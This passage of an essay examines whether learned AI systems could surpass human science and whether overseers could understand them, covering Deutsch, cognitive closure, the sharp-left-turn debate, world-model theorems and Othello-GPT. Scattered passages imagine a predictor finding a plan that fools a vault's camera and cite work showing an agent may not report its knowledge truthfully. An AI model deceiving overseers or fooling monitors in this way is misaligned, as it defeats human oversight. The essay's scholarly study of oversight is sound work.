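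Towell agrees that people learn well from few examples, but thinks they do so only on the kinds of problems that evolution tested. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is best on all possible problems. The theorem gives his view little support, because it counts every logically possible problem equally, including those with no regularity to learn. Physics has regularities, and the theorem is compatible with one style of reasoning being close to the best for the world we live in.

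Towell's argument from working memory is better. People can consider only about seven items at once. A notebook can store 500 variables, but a person still has to relate them a few at a time and might miss a pattern that involves all of them. His example is AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from the joint influence of many of its amino acids.

However, a pattern that doesn't show up in any small group of variables can still be easy to understand. Imagine 500 switches, each set by a coin toss, and a lamp that lights when an odd number of them are on. Knowing the positions of any seven switches, or even of 499, gives no information about the lamp. Yet the rule fits in one sentence, and a child could apply it by checking the switches one at a time. Gradient descent would have trouble finding the rule too, since learning only part of it doesn't improve predictions. Protein folding may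 have no such rule, but we can't conclude that from the limit on working memory.

Test scores don't settle the matter either. Towell says that people score around 85 per cent on ARC and AI systems significantly lower, but the best systems have since roughly matched people on the original version of the test. But Chollet's ratio also depends on how much experience a system needed, and language models learn from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

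Even if the threshold view is right, a learned system could still surpass human science by making discoveries sooner. Newton published his laws of motion in 1687, and quantum mechanics followed about 240 years later. A system that thinks a thousand times faster than people could do 240 years of thinking in less than three months. Soares anticipates the objection that a fast thinker would have to wait for experiments, and replies that people can speed up many of them. They can't speed up some observations, such as tracking Mars through a full orbit, which takes almost two years. The threshold view does rule out a difference in kind between human understanding and the system's, leaving only practical limits on what people can understand. This conclusion doesn't depend on the stronger claim that people could understand anything intelligible.

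### Physics came from culture

The same history looks less favourable to reward because the brain did not change shortly before physics appeared. Pothos and Widdows ask what about human minds allowed people to invent quantum mechanics, and much of their answer lies outside any single mind. People belong to "communities of knowledge", in which each person depends on a vast amount that others have worked out. Written language let these communities spread across the world and outlast their members. Printing made it easier to share accurate tables of the positions of the planets, and Galileo and Kepler adapted the telescope for astronomy. Quantum mechanics also had to fit measurements, such as the spectrum of hydrogen, that nobody could have made without instruments.

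Individual intelligence is still relevant. Stout and Hecht (2017) note that no other species comes close to the extent, diversity and complexity of human culture, and that some explain this mainly by the evolution of greater individual intelligence. Culture may have needed a better brain to start, but people had that brain for tens of thousands of years before anyone did physics.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, explains the delay by noting that, in most species, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. (The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical sudden leap in the abilities of AI systems.) Only genes carry over, and selection changes those slightly. Selection therefore shaped how animals learn but stored almost none of what they learned. Human culture removed this bottleneck by passing some knowledge on.

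To estimate the effect, Pope supposes that a brain makes two updates per second. Over a generation of 20 years, that comes to

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion updates,

while selection makes one. If only a ten-thousandth of what each generation learns survives in the culture, culture still advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. The calculation treats a change in a brain and a change in a gene pool as equal units of progress, which is hard to justify, although Pope thinks that the brain's updates are probably the better ones. The gap is so large that the conclusion would survive a considerable error.

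Pope argues that AI developers put most of their computing power into a single large training run and keep the result. Unlike evolution, they don't run billions of steps of learning, make one small change to the design and then delete everything. On this argument, a learned system has no billionfold waste to recover, so there is no reason to expect a leap like the one people made when culture began.

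Deployed models have a bottleneck too, but they keep most of what they learn, whereas in evolution most learning is lost. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the language models of 2024 to people with a form of amnesia, who remember what they learned up to a certain date but not yesterday's conversation. If such a model worked something out while helping a chemist, the result wasn't stored in its parameters. But most of a model's learning happens in training, so finding a way to retain the rest would help without multiplying its rate of learning by 100,000.

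Pope claims that the breadth of human ability came from centuries of expanding the "training data" available to each generation, a process he identifies with science. He expects AI systems to find it hard to become competent in a new domain without gathering data from it, just as human theories go only so far without experiments. This fits what Silver and Sutton say about learning from experience. But Pope also thinks that an AI could gather its own data, so the need for data doesn't limit it to human level. For example, an AI that set up a very fast cycle of collecting and analysing biological results might significantly outpace human scientists.

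Steven Byrnes reviews this debate in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* and puts more weight on people's ability to accumulate knowledge without new training data. Mathematics is perhaps the clearest case, because nobody gave mathematicians correct answers to learn from. They invented problems, tried ideas, noticed which ones were consistent, and built on the results for more than two thousand years.

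Pope and Byrnes disagree less than they seem to if we distinguish observations from answers. Physicists needed new observations, such as those made with telescopes, and could not have replaced them with thought alone. But nobody gave them answers, or even a list of questions. A learned system could do science in the same way if it could choose what to investigate, judge whether an idea makes sense and keep what it finds. A reward might produce these abilities, as natural selection did in people, but the system would still need time and access to the world to learn any physics.

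### How much one case can support

Human evolution happened once, and nobody can repeat it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that if evolution started again from around the stage of jellyfish, the results would almost certainly be different. They also point out that biologists are still guessing how the distinctive human traits evolved.

The human case is also subject to a selection effect. Suppose that evolution leads to physicists on half of all planets with life, or on only one in a billion. Anyone who can ask the question will find that it happened on their own planet. The observation has a probability close to 1 on either hypothesis, so by Bayes' rule it barely changes the odds between them. Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such situations, and some hold that our existence does favour the hypothesis with more observers. Evidence from other species is less affected by the problem,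 because people would be here to study crows whether or not crows were clever. Pothos and Widdows cite evidence that crows and their relatives solve problems about as well as chimpanzees do. This suggests evolution can reach flexible problem-solving by more than one route, but the evidence doesn't extend to science.

Pope argues that if we know the mechanism behind an event in human evolution, and AI development lacks that mechanism, we shouldn't cite evolution even as an illustration. He imagines a carmaker whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers may have to worry about fires, but they can learn nothing about fuel tanks from its crashes. Pope's rule is persuasive for predictions about the speed of AI progress, where his account of culture explains the human leap and gives a reason not to expect another.

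Humans can do physics even though natural selection never selected for it, and this one example is enough to refute the idea that an optimised system can only become good at what its optimiser rewards. Showing how often unrewarded abilities appear and how far they go requires evidence from learned systems themselves. Researchers can collect that evidence by training many systems under different conditions and testing them on problems unlike any in their training.

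## The case that anything intelligible is within reach of human science

Even if a learned system became far better at physics than its training required, people might still be able to understand everything it knew. David Deutsch, a physicist who helped found quantum computing, thinks they necessarily could. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he argues that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that has an explanation, given enough time, memory and tools.

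### From universal computation to universal explanation

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a paper tape. He showed that one such machine can do the work of all the others if it has the right program and enough tape. Today's computers are universal in this sense. Deutsch regards this as a fact about physics, because physical laws determine what a machine can compute. In an interview with the investor Naval Ravikant, he says that aliens from Alpha Centauri could have computers that are faster and have more memory than ours, but those computers couldn't compute anything ours can't unless quantum theory is wrong.

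Patel, in *David Deutsch*, an interview for his podcast, asked why AIs should be no more fundamentally intelligent than people. Deutsch's reasoning comes to roughly this:

1. Given enough time and memory, a universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run.
2. The human brain is a universal computer.
3. People can use tools to gain as much speed and memory as any other mind has.
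4. To understand an explanation is to run a suitable program.
5. So people can understand any explanation that any other mind can.

Deutsch argues that even if another mind had a special organ for concepts we lack, as some people suspect, people could be fitted with a device that did the same job. He reasons that the organ would affect the rest of the brain only through electrical and chemical signals, which a device could also compute.

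Demis Hassabis of DeepMind accepts much of this. In an argument with Yann LeCun that The Decoder reported, he called brains and large AI models approximate Turing machines, able in theory to learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. LeCun's complaint that people are bad at chess is also consistent with this view, since he blames their slow search and small memory. But Hassabis adds data to the limits of time and memory that Deutsch names, and tools that speed up thinking don't supply data.

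The fourth step is the contested one. A person could run Llama 3.1 405B, the language model from the previous section, with a pencil. For each token, the model needs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 810 billion operations in all. At one operation per second, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, each token would take about 112,500 years. Someone who lived long enough to finish would have the model's answer but might not understand even the question. One reader, commenting on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online post that quotes the book at length, says that the understanding in such a case must belong to the person and pencil together, not to the brain. Another reader denies that Deutsch equates understanding with computing. The second reader may be right, but then Deutsch needs a separate reason to move from universal computation to universal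 explanation.

Deutsch guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone made intricate enough changes to its neurons. If so, apes have nearly the right hardware and can't understand quantum theory because they lack the program. The argument therefore has to show that the human program can grow into any other, which the universality of the hardware doesn't establish. In the book, Deutsch says that the relevant abilities seem to have arrived in people in "one jump to universality". He knows of no plausible argument that they come at different levels, so he "tentatively" assumes that they don't.

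Patel raised the related problem that more than a fifth of American adults score at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, where people can't reliably find the expiry date on a driving licence. Deutsch attributes this almost entirely to culture and motivation. To learn quantum computing, these people might first have to learn a whole way of thinking, as immigrants have to learn a language, and they would have to want to. But then saying that a person "can" understand something means only that they would in suitable circumstances, which may never arise.

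Deutsch also argues that the opposing view is weak. The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch answers that if more speed and memory wouldn't help us understand them, Rees is in effect saying that part of the world has no explanation, which is no better than believing in Greek gods. As he told Patel, anyone who calls something impossible should explain why. Mathematicians have done this for undecidable questions, which no general procedure can settle. In his view, even a law of physics that contained an undecidable function would still be intelligible, because physicists could study the function's properties without being able to calculate its values.

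Deutsch's rule puts the burden of proof on the pessimist, whereas Christiano and colleagues put it on the optimist. The rule works well for scientists, who would lose a great deal by giving up on hard problems too soon, but poorly for someone guarding a vault, because a plan can be unsafe even if nobody has proved that it is beyond human understanding.

### Does language set a ceiling?

Another argument for the same conclusion is that no mind can differ from ours in kind because we already have language. James Miles, in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* (2024), bases a version of it on the biologist John Maynard Smith, who counted language as the last of eight major transitions in evolution. Miles argues that complex brains and shared concepts let people live in groups far larger than any other primate's. In his account, culture rather than genes then held these groups together, and natural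 selection stopped making people cleverer. He concludes that no species anywhere will evolve an intelligence much above our own.

However, some people in a society held together by culture can still have more children than others, so it isn't clear that selection would stop. Even if Miles is right about evolved species, his argument doesn't apply to machines, because gradient descent keeps lowering the loss after a system has learned to use language.

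A better argument would start from what language can express. People can use a limited vocabulary and grammar to form an unlimited number of sentences, define new words and write down the rules of any calculation, so it's hard to see what further expressive power another mind could have. But Chomsky (2014), replying to Deutsch in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, warns against this kind of inference. He points out that none of the infinitely many sentences in English is Greek. The infinitely many whole numbers don't include all the real numbers. An endless series of better explanations could likewise leave some things out.

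Chomsky's examples show that something infinite can still be incomplete. But they give less support to his view that people face permanent limits, because English speakers can learn Greek, and mathematicians worked out how to define the real numbers from whole numbers.

### Closed minds

The philosopher Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), gives the usual definition of a limit in principle on what a mind can understand. A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can never extend to grasping it. Monkeys are presumably closed to the property of being an electron. McGinn also imagines a mind that works as David Hume thought ours did, whose ideas are all copies of sense impressions. It might see iron rust and wonder why, but it could never form the concept of an atom. A cognitively closed mind can therefore recognise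 a problem that it cannot solve.

McGinn thinks people are in this position with consciousness. He argues that some natural property of the brain must explain why we have experiences, but that we can't find it by introspection, which shows us the experiences without their link to the brain. He thinks we can't find it by examining the brain either, since our senses reveal only more matter arranged in space. A complete theory would also have to tell us what a bat's experience is like, which he believes we could never grasp.

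The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which they aren't. What counts as a mystery depends on the species. Rats can't learn a maze that depends on prime numbers, because they have no concept of a prime. Ants navigate in ways that people can match only with instruments. Chomsky considers it a truism that people have such limits, because what gives an organism its abilities also restricts them. For example, the genes that cause an embryo to grow arms and legs prevent it from growing wings.

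In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Jerry Fodor used the term "epistemic boundedness" for built-in limits on what a creature can think. Much of the book is about modules, parts of the mind that each do one job and have little access to information in the rest of the mind. But he pointed out that a mind without modules could be bounded too. It might weigh evidence perfectly and still choose only among the hypotheses its structure allowed it to form.

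Thomas Nagel, in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), defended the realist premise that the world doesn't depend on what we can think about it. He imagined people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine. They have language but can't understand some truths in physics and mathematics. Those truths would still hold if nobody else existed. Nagel saw no reason why some cleverer beings couldn't likewise understand truths that we can't.

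These views answer Deutsch's charge that closure is an appeal to the supernatural. McGinn insists that consciousness has a natural explanation, which a different type of mind might be able to understand. But Deutsch is right that a general suspicion of limits on human understanding explains nothing about any particular problem. McGinn at least tries to explain why we fail to solve the problem of consciousness, and he calls our long failure "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive".

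### Objections to closure

Nobody can name a truth that they couldn't grasp, but this is no evidence about whether such truths exist, because we would fail to name one either way. Some people still take it as a reason to doubt that they exist. Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs Will Match and Exceed Human-Level Intelligence* reports LeCun making the similar point that the only problems we can imagine are the ones we can imagine. Nagel's nine-year-olds couldn't name a truth beyond their grasp either. The same difficulty makes it hard to support closure with evidence. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* includes the comment that the most we could do is notice that we are confused, and people are also confused by problems that they later solve.

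McGinn wants to show that a true theory of certain things is inaccessible to us in principle. Vlerick and Boudry (2017) object more specifically, in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, that being psychologically closed to something doesn't make it inaccessible in this stronger sense. For example, nobody can picture an electron that has no definite position, but physicists have the theory of quantum mechanics and use it every day. The philosopher Diana Pérez traces much of McGinn's case to his modular conception of the mind. If people can combine what they know from different areas, a limit on introspection or the senses needn't limit thought as a whole.

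Chomsky's favourite historical example can be read both ways. Galileo and his successors thought that to understand something was to show how a machine with touching parts could produce it. Isaac Newton's gravity acted across empty space, which Newton called an absurdity. According to Chomsky, physicists never overcame this difficulty and instead lowered their aim from making the world intelligible to finding intelligible theories about it. But the theory of gravity gave people what they needed to predict tides and launch satellites, and Einstein later replaced action at a distance with a curvature of space and time. On de Regt and Dieks's test, a physicist understands gravity if they can see without calculating that a satellite that speeds up will climb to a higher orbit, even if gravity still feels strange.

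The examples of rats and monkeys are also open to doubt. As far as anyone knows, these animals don't give explanations, so the gap between them and us may not be the first of many steps. Deutsch can say that a creature either explains things or doesn't. Nagel's nine-year-olds are a harder case for him, because they do explain things. He would probably say that they lack memory or speed, or that their software could be improved. It's hard to think of a failure to understand that he couldn't describe in one of these ways, and he told Patel that no experiment could refute his view.

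### How long would it take?

An overseer has to decide whether to allow a plan before it runs, and universality doesn't guarantee understanding by any particular date. Someone who reads 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, gets through 120,000 words a day. At 250 days a year that is 30 million words, and over a career of 40 years it comes to

250 × 60 × 8 × 250 × 40 = 1.2 billion words.

Large models have around a trillion parameters. If reading one parameter took as long as reading one word, reading the whole model once would take 833 careers, and its developers would probably replace it within a year or two.

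We can't infer from this figure how long it would take to understand the model, since reading every parameter is probably the wrong approach. Nobody understands a gas by tracking its molecules. As Deutsch told Naval, a gas as a whole moves irreversibly although no single molecule does, and a short theory describes this. Chemists explain a great deal in terms of acids, a concept that would never appear in a description of every particle. A trillion parameters might similarly implement a few principles that fit on a page.

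But they might not. Most long strings of digits have no short description. There are 2ⁿ strings of n binary digits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻²⁰ descriptions that are more than 20 digits shorter, so fewer than one string in a million can be shortened by that much. A network that predicts new cases well must have found some regularity, so its parameters aren't simply random, but its knowledge could still be a huge collection of special cases that has no summary. Deutsch could reply that such a collection explains nothing, so his claim about explanations still stands. Digital Trends' *The father of quantum computing believes AGI will be a person* reports that he already sees current models as offering correlations without explanations. Yet the predictor in the vault could use such correlations to find a plan that fools the camera.

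Even when there is a short explanation, people still have to find it. Deutsch discusses a chain of dominoes that tests for prime numbers, and adds that for some arrangements nobody will know for the next 10,000 years why a particular domino stays up.

He answers the problem of speed by saying that people can use any faster computer to speed up their own thinking. Patel doubted that this would be easy, and at present nobody can attach a data centre to a brain. A commenter on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* allows that a gradually enlarged mind could come to understand anything, but says that it couldn't then explain everything to its earlier self, just as he couldn't explain group theory to his kindergarten self. If that is right, an enlarged mind's ability to understand would be of little help to an overseer whose own mind hasn't been enlarged.

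A more realistic plan is to use machines to interpret a learned system's results. According to 72news.ru's *Физик описал антиутопию будущего науки из-за ИИ* (2026), the physicist Mario Krenn expects computers to produce solutions in physics that physicists can't understand, which he calls completely unacceptable. He hopes that tools, which may themselves be neural networks, will break these solutions into manageable pieces. People would then have to know whether the pieces were faithful to the original. Researchers have begun to test with chess players whether people can learn concepts from a machine in this way.

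### Dividing the work

If 833 people each read a different part of the model, they could finish it in one career, and about 33,000 people could finish it in a year. Scientists already divide up their work, so perhaps the scientific community could understand the model even if no single scientist did.

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a 99-author physics paper on the lifetime of certain particles. No author had the expertise or the time to do the whole experiment, and some wouldn't have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number. Hardwig thought that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, by relying on others who do, or the knowledge belongs to the group and not to any individual. He also defended the principle that if I have good reasons to believe that you have good reasons to believe something, then I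 have good reasons to believe it too.

Other writers go further in treating groups as knowers. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), Edwin Hutchins described how a crew works out its ship's position. Some sailors take bearings, others record and plot them, and the team as a whole does the calculation. Alexander Bird argued in *Social Knowing* (2010) that science can know a result that every individual has forgotten, as long as anyone who needs it can still find it in the journals.

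These are mainly accounts of knowing, which is easier to share than understanding. If each of 833 readers has an equal part of the model, about 99.9 per cent of pairs of parameters are split between two readers. The readers can combine their work from short summaries only if each summary keeps whatever affects the other parts. This is easy for the lamp from the previous section, which lights when an odd number of 500 switches are on. Five people could check a hundred switches each and report only "odd" or "even", and anyone could combine the five reports. But if the effect of each switch depended on the exact positions of many others, a short report would leave out something essential, and the group couldn't put the parts together without going back to the details.

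The physicists also began with a shared theory. Somebody had designed the experiment and so understood how its parts fitted together, even without being able to check each one. Nobody designs the internal workings of a trained network like this. People who divided up the work of reading one would have the parts before they knew how they fitted together, and might never find out. The group could then have a complete record of what the network does, with each member able to vouch for one share of it, while nobody could tell what the network would do in a new situation. By de Regt and Dieks's standard, such a group would have essentially no understanding of the network.

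People often have good reason to act on things they don't fully understand. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* mentions metformin, a diabetes drug that doctors have used for about 70 years without fully knowing how it works. Doctors trust it because of a long series of human studies and trials. The essay warns that AI systems could produce more findings than any institution could work through, so that useful discoveries would be lost. An overseer might then rely on Hardwig's principle and accept what a system says because the system has good reasons for it. But the principle requires evidence that the system has good reasons and is reporting them honestly, and an overseer who can't follow the reasons has to get that evidence in another way.

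### What the two positions allow

Deutsch's position allows that people may take a very long time to understand what a machine has learned. He accepts that the dominoes may take 10,000 years to explain, that some calculations would outlast the universe, and that having no limit on what people can understand doesn't guarantee that they will make progress. If the vault's owner needed a century of study to understand the theft, Deutsch would still be right, but the owner would understand it too late to save the diamond.

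Even if people can't grasp some truths, machines may not be able to either. Chomsky says only that a differently structured intelligence *might* find our mysteries simple. McGinn's premise that every mind works by some principles, and Fodor's point about the hypotheses a mind can form, apply to neural networks as much as to brains. A network trained on human text may also pick up many human concepts, including their gaps. And gradient descent can miss a rule as simple as the one for the lamp. A network could be capable of understanding more than people in some areas and much less in others.

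## The case that reward teaches shortcuts, and what theorems and tests show

Gradient descent can miss a simple rule, and a system can score well without one. Sceptics conclude that training on results teaches a system whatever works on the training cases, which may not be an account of the world. They dispute the second premise of the argument from reward, that a better world model earns more reward wherever the task calls for one. If few tasks call for a world model, or if a shortcut earns just as much reward, a high score is not evidence that the system understands the world.

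Sceptics have various names for what such a system learns instead. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman describes perception as an "interface" that helps an animal survive without showing it the world as it is. The roboticist Rodney Brooks held that the world is its own best model, so a robot that keeps looking and reacting can behave intelligently without any internal picture of its surroundings. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) discusses this view. Machine-learning researchers contrast world models with "surface statistics" or "bags of heuristics", meaning collections of rules of thumb that each work in a narrow range of cases. David Deutsch makes a closely related complaint, that current models offer correlations without explanations.

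### Fitness beats truth

Hoffman's argument about evolution offers another lesson from the analogy with natural selection. He thinks perception need not resemble reality at all. The orthodox view, which *Evolving useful delusions* (2014) calls "critical realism", is that perception resembles reality without capturing all of it. According to *Scientists in silico?* (2017), Hoffman and his co-workers compare what we see to the icons on a computer screen, which let us use files without showing us what the files really are.

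Mark, Marion and Hoffman first supported this with simulations. According to *Building the Observer into the System* (2014), agents that responded only to payoffs outcompeted agents that responded to the actual distribution of resources. To see how this can happen, suppose that places hold 1, 2, 3 or 4 units of water, each equally often, and that an animal does best with a moderate amount, so it gets 10 points from a place with 2 or 3 units and nothing from any other. The animal chooses between two places and sees each only as green or red. If green means 3 or 4 units and red means 1 or 2, half the places of each colour are good, so the animal averages 5 points. If green instead means 2 or 3 units and red means 1 or 4, the animal fails only when both places are red, which happens a quarter of the time, so it averages 7.5. The second way of seeing is better for survival, even though it can't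 distinguish 1 unit of water from 4.

Prakash, Stephens, Hoffman, Singh and Fields later proved a theorem, "Fitness Beats Truth", that compares two ways of using the senses. For example, a rustle in the grass might be the wind 60 per cent of the time and a snake 40 per cent. A truth-first animal assumes the most likely cause, the wind, and stays to eat a meal worth 5 points. A fitness-first animal averages the payoffs of staying across both possibilities, weighted by their probabilities. If an animal that stays loses 50 points when there is a snake, the average is 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 50 = −17, so the fitness-first animal leaves. According to *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024), the fitness-first animal always drives the truth-first animal to extinction in the proof, and Prakash and colleagues conclude that all species are fitness-first.

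Critics object to the theorem's assumptions. *On the Evolution of Subjective Experience* (2020) calls the basic result circular, since evolution favours whatever improves fitness, and says it gives no guidance on finding the features that matter for fitness. The snake example shows the problem, because the fitness-first animal can't calculate −17 without knowing how often a rustle is a snake. That is a fact about the world, and the truth-first animal throws it away. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* distinguishes cases in which fitness needs truth from those in which a shortcut is enough, but the theorem doesn't establish which are more common.

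*n Walks in the Fictional Woods* (2023) points out that the proof also assumes that the payoffs never change. *When Does Less Information Pay?* (2026) cites a reply by Berke and colleagues, who used evolutionary simulations to argue that flexible goals require accurate perception. Extending the water example shows why they might. Suppose that on hot days the animal needs as much water as it can get, so that 3 or 4 units are worth 10 points and 1 or 2 are worth nothing. The eye that did well on ordinary days averages only 5 points on hot ones. For 1, 2, 3 and 4 units of water, the payoffs on ordinary and hot days are now (0, 0), (10, 0), (10, 10) and (0, 10), which are all different. An eye tuned to payoffs on both kinds of day would have to distinguish all four amounts, which is the same as seeing how much water there is.

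### What an agent must know to cope with change

Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved general versions of this point. Richens and Everitt (2024) note in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an older theorem, by Conant and Ashby in 1970, shows only that some optimal controller of a system is a deterministic function of the system's state. Such a function could be trivial, so the theorem doesn't show that every good controller must contain a model of the system, as it is often said to.

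Their own theorem describes the environment by a causal Bayes net, in which every arrow runs from cause to effect. An intervention changes a variable from outside, like the hand on the barometer's needle. The agent's regret is

δ = E*[U] − E[U],

where E*[U] is the average payoff of the best possible decisions and E[U] is that of the agent's own. Richens and Everitt require the regret to stay below some limit after any local intervention, which replaces a variable's value with a fixed value or some function of the old one, and after any random mixture of such interventions. The agent knows which change has occurred but can't retrain.

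If an agent meets this condition, its decisions are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that influences the payoff. The model is exact if the agent is optimal. When regret is small, the error grows in proportion to δ. The result holds for almost all environments. The exceptions are finely tuned ones in which some variable changes without affecting the average payoff.

The method of reconstruction is to look for the point at which the agent's decision switches. Imagine a forecaster who earns a point for a correct bet on whether there will be a storm, in a place where storms come one day in five. We say that with probability q someone will push the barometer's needle down, and that otherwise a storm is certain. The needle has no effect on the weather, so the chance of a storm is

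0.2q + (1 − q) = 1 − 0.8q.

An ideal forecaster bets on a storm until this chance falls to one half, at q = 0.625, and bets against it after that. If we see the switch at 0.625, we can calculate that the chance of a storm after someone pushes the needle is 20 per cent. A forecaster who had learned only that storms usually follow a low needle would never switch. A forecaster with a regret of up to 0.1 could switch anywhere between about 0.56 and 0.69, and we could then conclude only that the chance of a storm after a push was between 11 and 27 per cent.

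Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had some treatment. To keep making good decisions without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause the symptoms. The theorem covers only tasks like diagnosis, in which the decision doesn't change the facts that determine the payoff. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) lists a later paper that extends it to tasks where the decision does change them.

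The theorem doesn't show that training will produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt acknowledge that rewarding a system in many environments gives it an incentive to learn a causal model, but that it can't learn one if the training data don't determine which model is correct. For example, more computing power wouldn't be enough for a system that had only records of barometers and storms. It would need further assumptions or an experiment.

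### Many goals in one environment

The second theorem, by Richens, Abel and colleagues, varies the agent's goals and keeps the environment fixed. The environment has a finite number of states, and Pₛₛ′(a) is the probability that action a in state s leads next to state s′. These probabilities never change, and a world model here is an estimate of them. The agent can see the current state in full and can get from any state to any other. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as cleaning the kitchen, then cleaning the living room, then returning to a charging point. It can also be a choice between several sequences. Its depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.

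The condition on the agent is that, for every goal up to depth n,

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent succeeds).

The agent's choices then determine an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a transition with probability 0.3, an agent that succeeds at least 90 per cent as often as the best possible one must encode that probability to within 0.22 if it can handle goals of depth 11, and to within 0.07 if it can handle goals of depth 101. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best must still encode it to within 0.07 if it achieves that rate on goals of depth 1,001. Long goals require an accurate model because small errors add up.

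To estimate the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, Richens and colleagues offer the agent a choice between two goals. Both require it to take action a in state s, observe the outcome and return to s, repeating this for n trials. The agent achieves the first goal if the outcome is s′ at most r times, and the second if it is s′ more than r times. The goals begin with different actions, so the agent's first action shows which it has chosen. If the probability is 0.3 and n is 100, the median number of s′ outcomes is 30. An ideal agent therefore chooses the second goal when r is 29 or less and the first when r is 30 or more, and the switch at 30 gives the estimate 30/100.

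They tested this on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The proof needs only a small family of simple goals, so practicing those could give an agent enough knowledge, in principle, to achieve any other goal in the same environment. This supports the hope that general ability can come from narrow rewards, although an agent might encode the knowledge without being able to use it.

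By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent whose goal covers only the next step needs no world model, because it only has to know which action is most likely to produce the desired state. An observer can learn nothing useful about the actual probabilities from its choices. Each animal in the fitness-beats-truth proof is in much the same position, because it chooses between territories according to one fixed set of payoffs. The theorems are therefore compatible. How much truth a reward forces a system to learn depends on how varied its tasks are and how far ahead it has to plan.

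The kind of variety matters too. To plan for new goals, an agent must know what each action leads to, but it need not know which of two simultaneous events causes the other. Adapting to changed environments can require knowing that as well, so it takes strictly more knowledge.

Even a capable agent can be ignorant of rare events. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, an agent that succeeds 90 per cent as often as the best agent at depth 101 could misestimate that probability by 0.0047, nearly five times its true value. In the guarded vault, the owner might need to know about exactly this kind of event, such as a rare fault that blinds the camera.

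Richens and colleagues think their method of extracting an agent's world model could help people oversee agents that know more than they do. But a person has to describe the goals in terms of the environment's states, and the overseer may not know which states are relevant. The theorem also assumes that the agent sees everything, though *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that don't. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that having a model doesn't guarantee that a similar kind of agent will report it truthfully.

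### A board inside the network

Experiments can show what networks learn when their training falls short of the theorems' conditions. The best-known use Othello, a game in which one move can flip several of the opponent's discs. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes Othello-GPT, a network that learned to predict the next move from lists of earlier moves and was never given a picture of the board. Nearly all its predictions were legal moves. To find out whether the network kept track of the position, the researchers trained probes, small programs that read a particular fact from a network's internal activity, and the probes recovered the position. When the researchers changed the activity to match a different position, the network's predictions changed to fit that position.

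*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares this to hearing an animal call out legal moves for a game you are playing, then finding that it has laid out seeds in a grid that shows the position. It would be hard to keep believing that the animal had only noticed which calls tend to follow which.

The first probes had to be fairly complicated, and the representation seemed to be nonlinear "in an essential way". But the researchers had been looking for black, white and empty squares. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that the network instead sorted squares into "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to the player about to move. With these categories, a weighted sum was enough to read the board. The network's categories differed only slightly from the researchers', but somebody still had to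 guess them. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), the same kind of probe succeeds even on a single-layer network. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports recovering the board from seven different language models with up to 99 per cent accuracy.

A network may represent a game board without using that representation for new tasks. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained five kinds of network on 20 million Othello games, after which the networks' top choices were legal more than 99 per cent of the time. They then trained each network further on small sets of examples in which every position had a random label, 0 or 1. A network that generalised from the board would give the same label to different orders of moves that led to the same position, but these networks often didn't. They also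 tended to give the same label to different positions that had the same legal moves. When one network learned to draw the board, its drawings often had some squares wrong but still allowed the right set of legal moves. It had apparently learned about as much of the board as its original task required.

Other results from the same experiments are more favourable to the networks. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, to identify which Othello player had more discs. It was right 95.6 per cent of the time if it had first learned to predict legal moves, and 75.4 per cent if it hadn't. Learning to predict moves had taught it a good deal about the board that it could use for another task.

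### Orbits without gravity

Vafa and colleagues' main experiment tested whether a network that learned to predict orbits would also learn the force that explains them. The experiment was modelled on the history of astronomy. Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions because he had found that they move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also applies to falling objects and tides.

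They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. Its forecasts accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position, even in solar systems it had never seen. Vafa and colleagues then trained it further to state the force on a planet, which by Newton's law is

F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. They first gave it the true forces at 1 per cent of the points on the orbits of our own solar system. It filled in the others badly.

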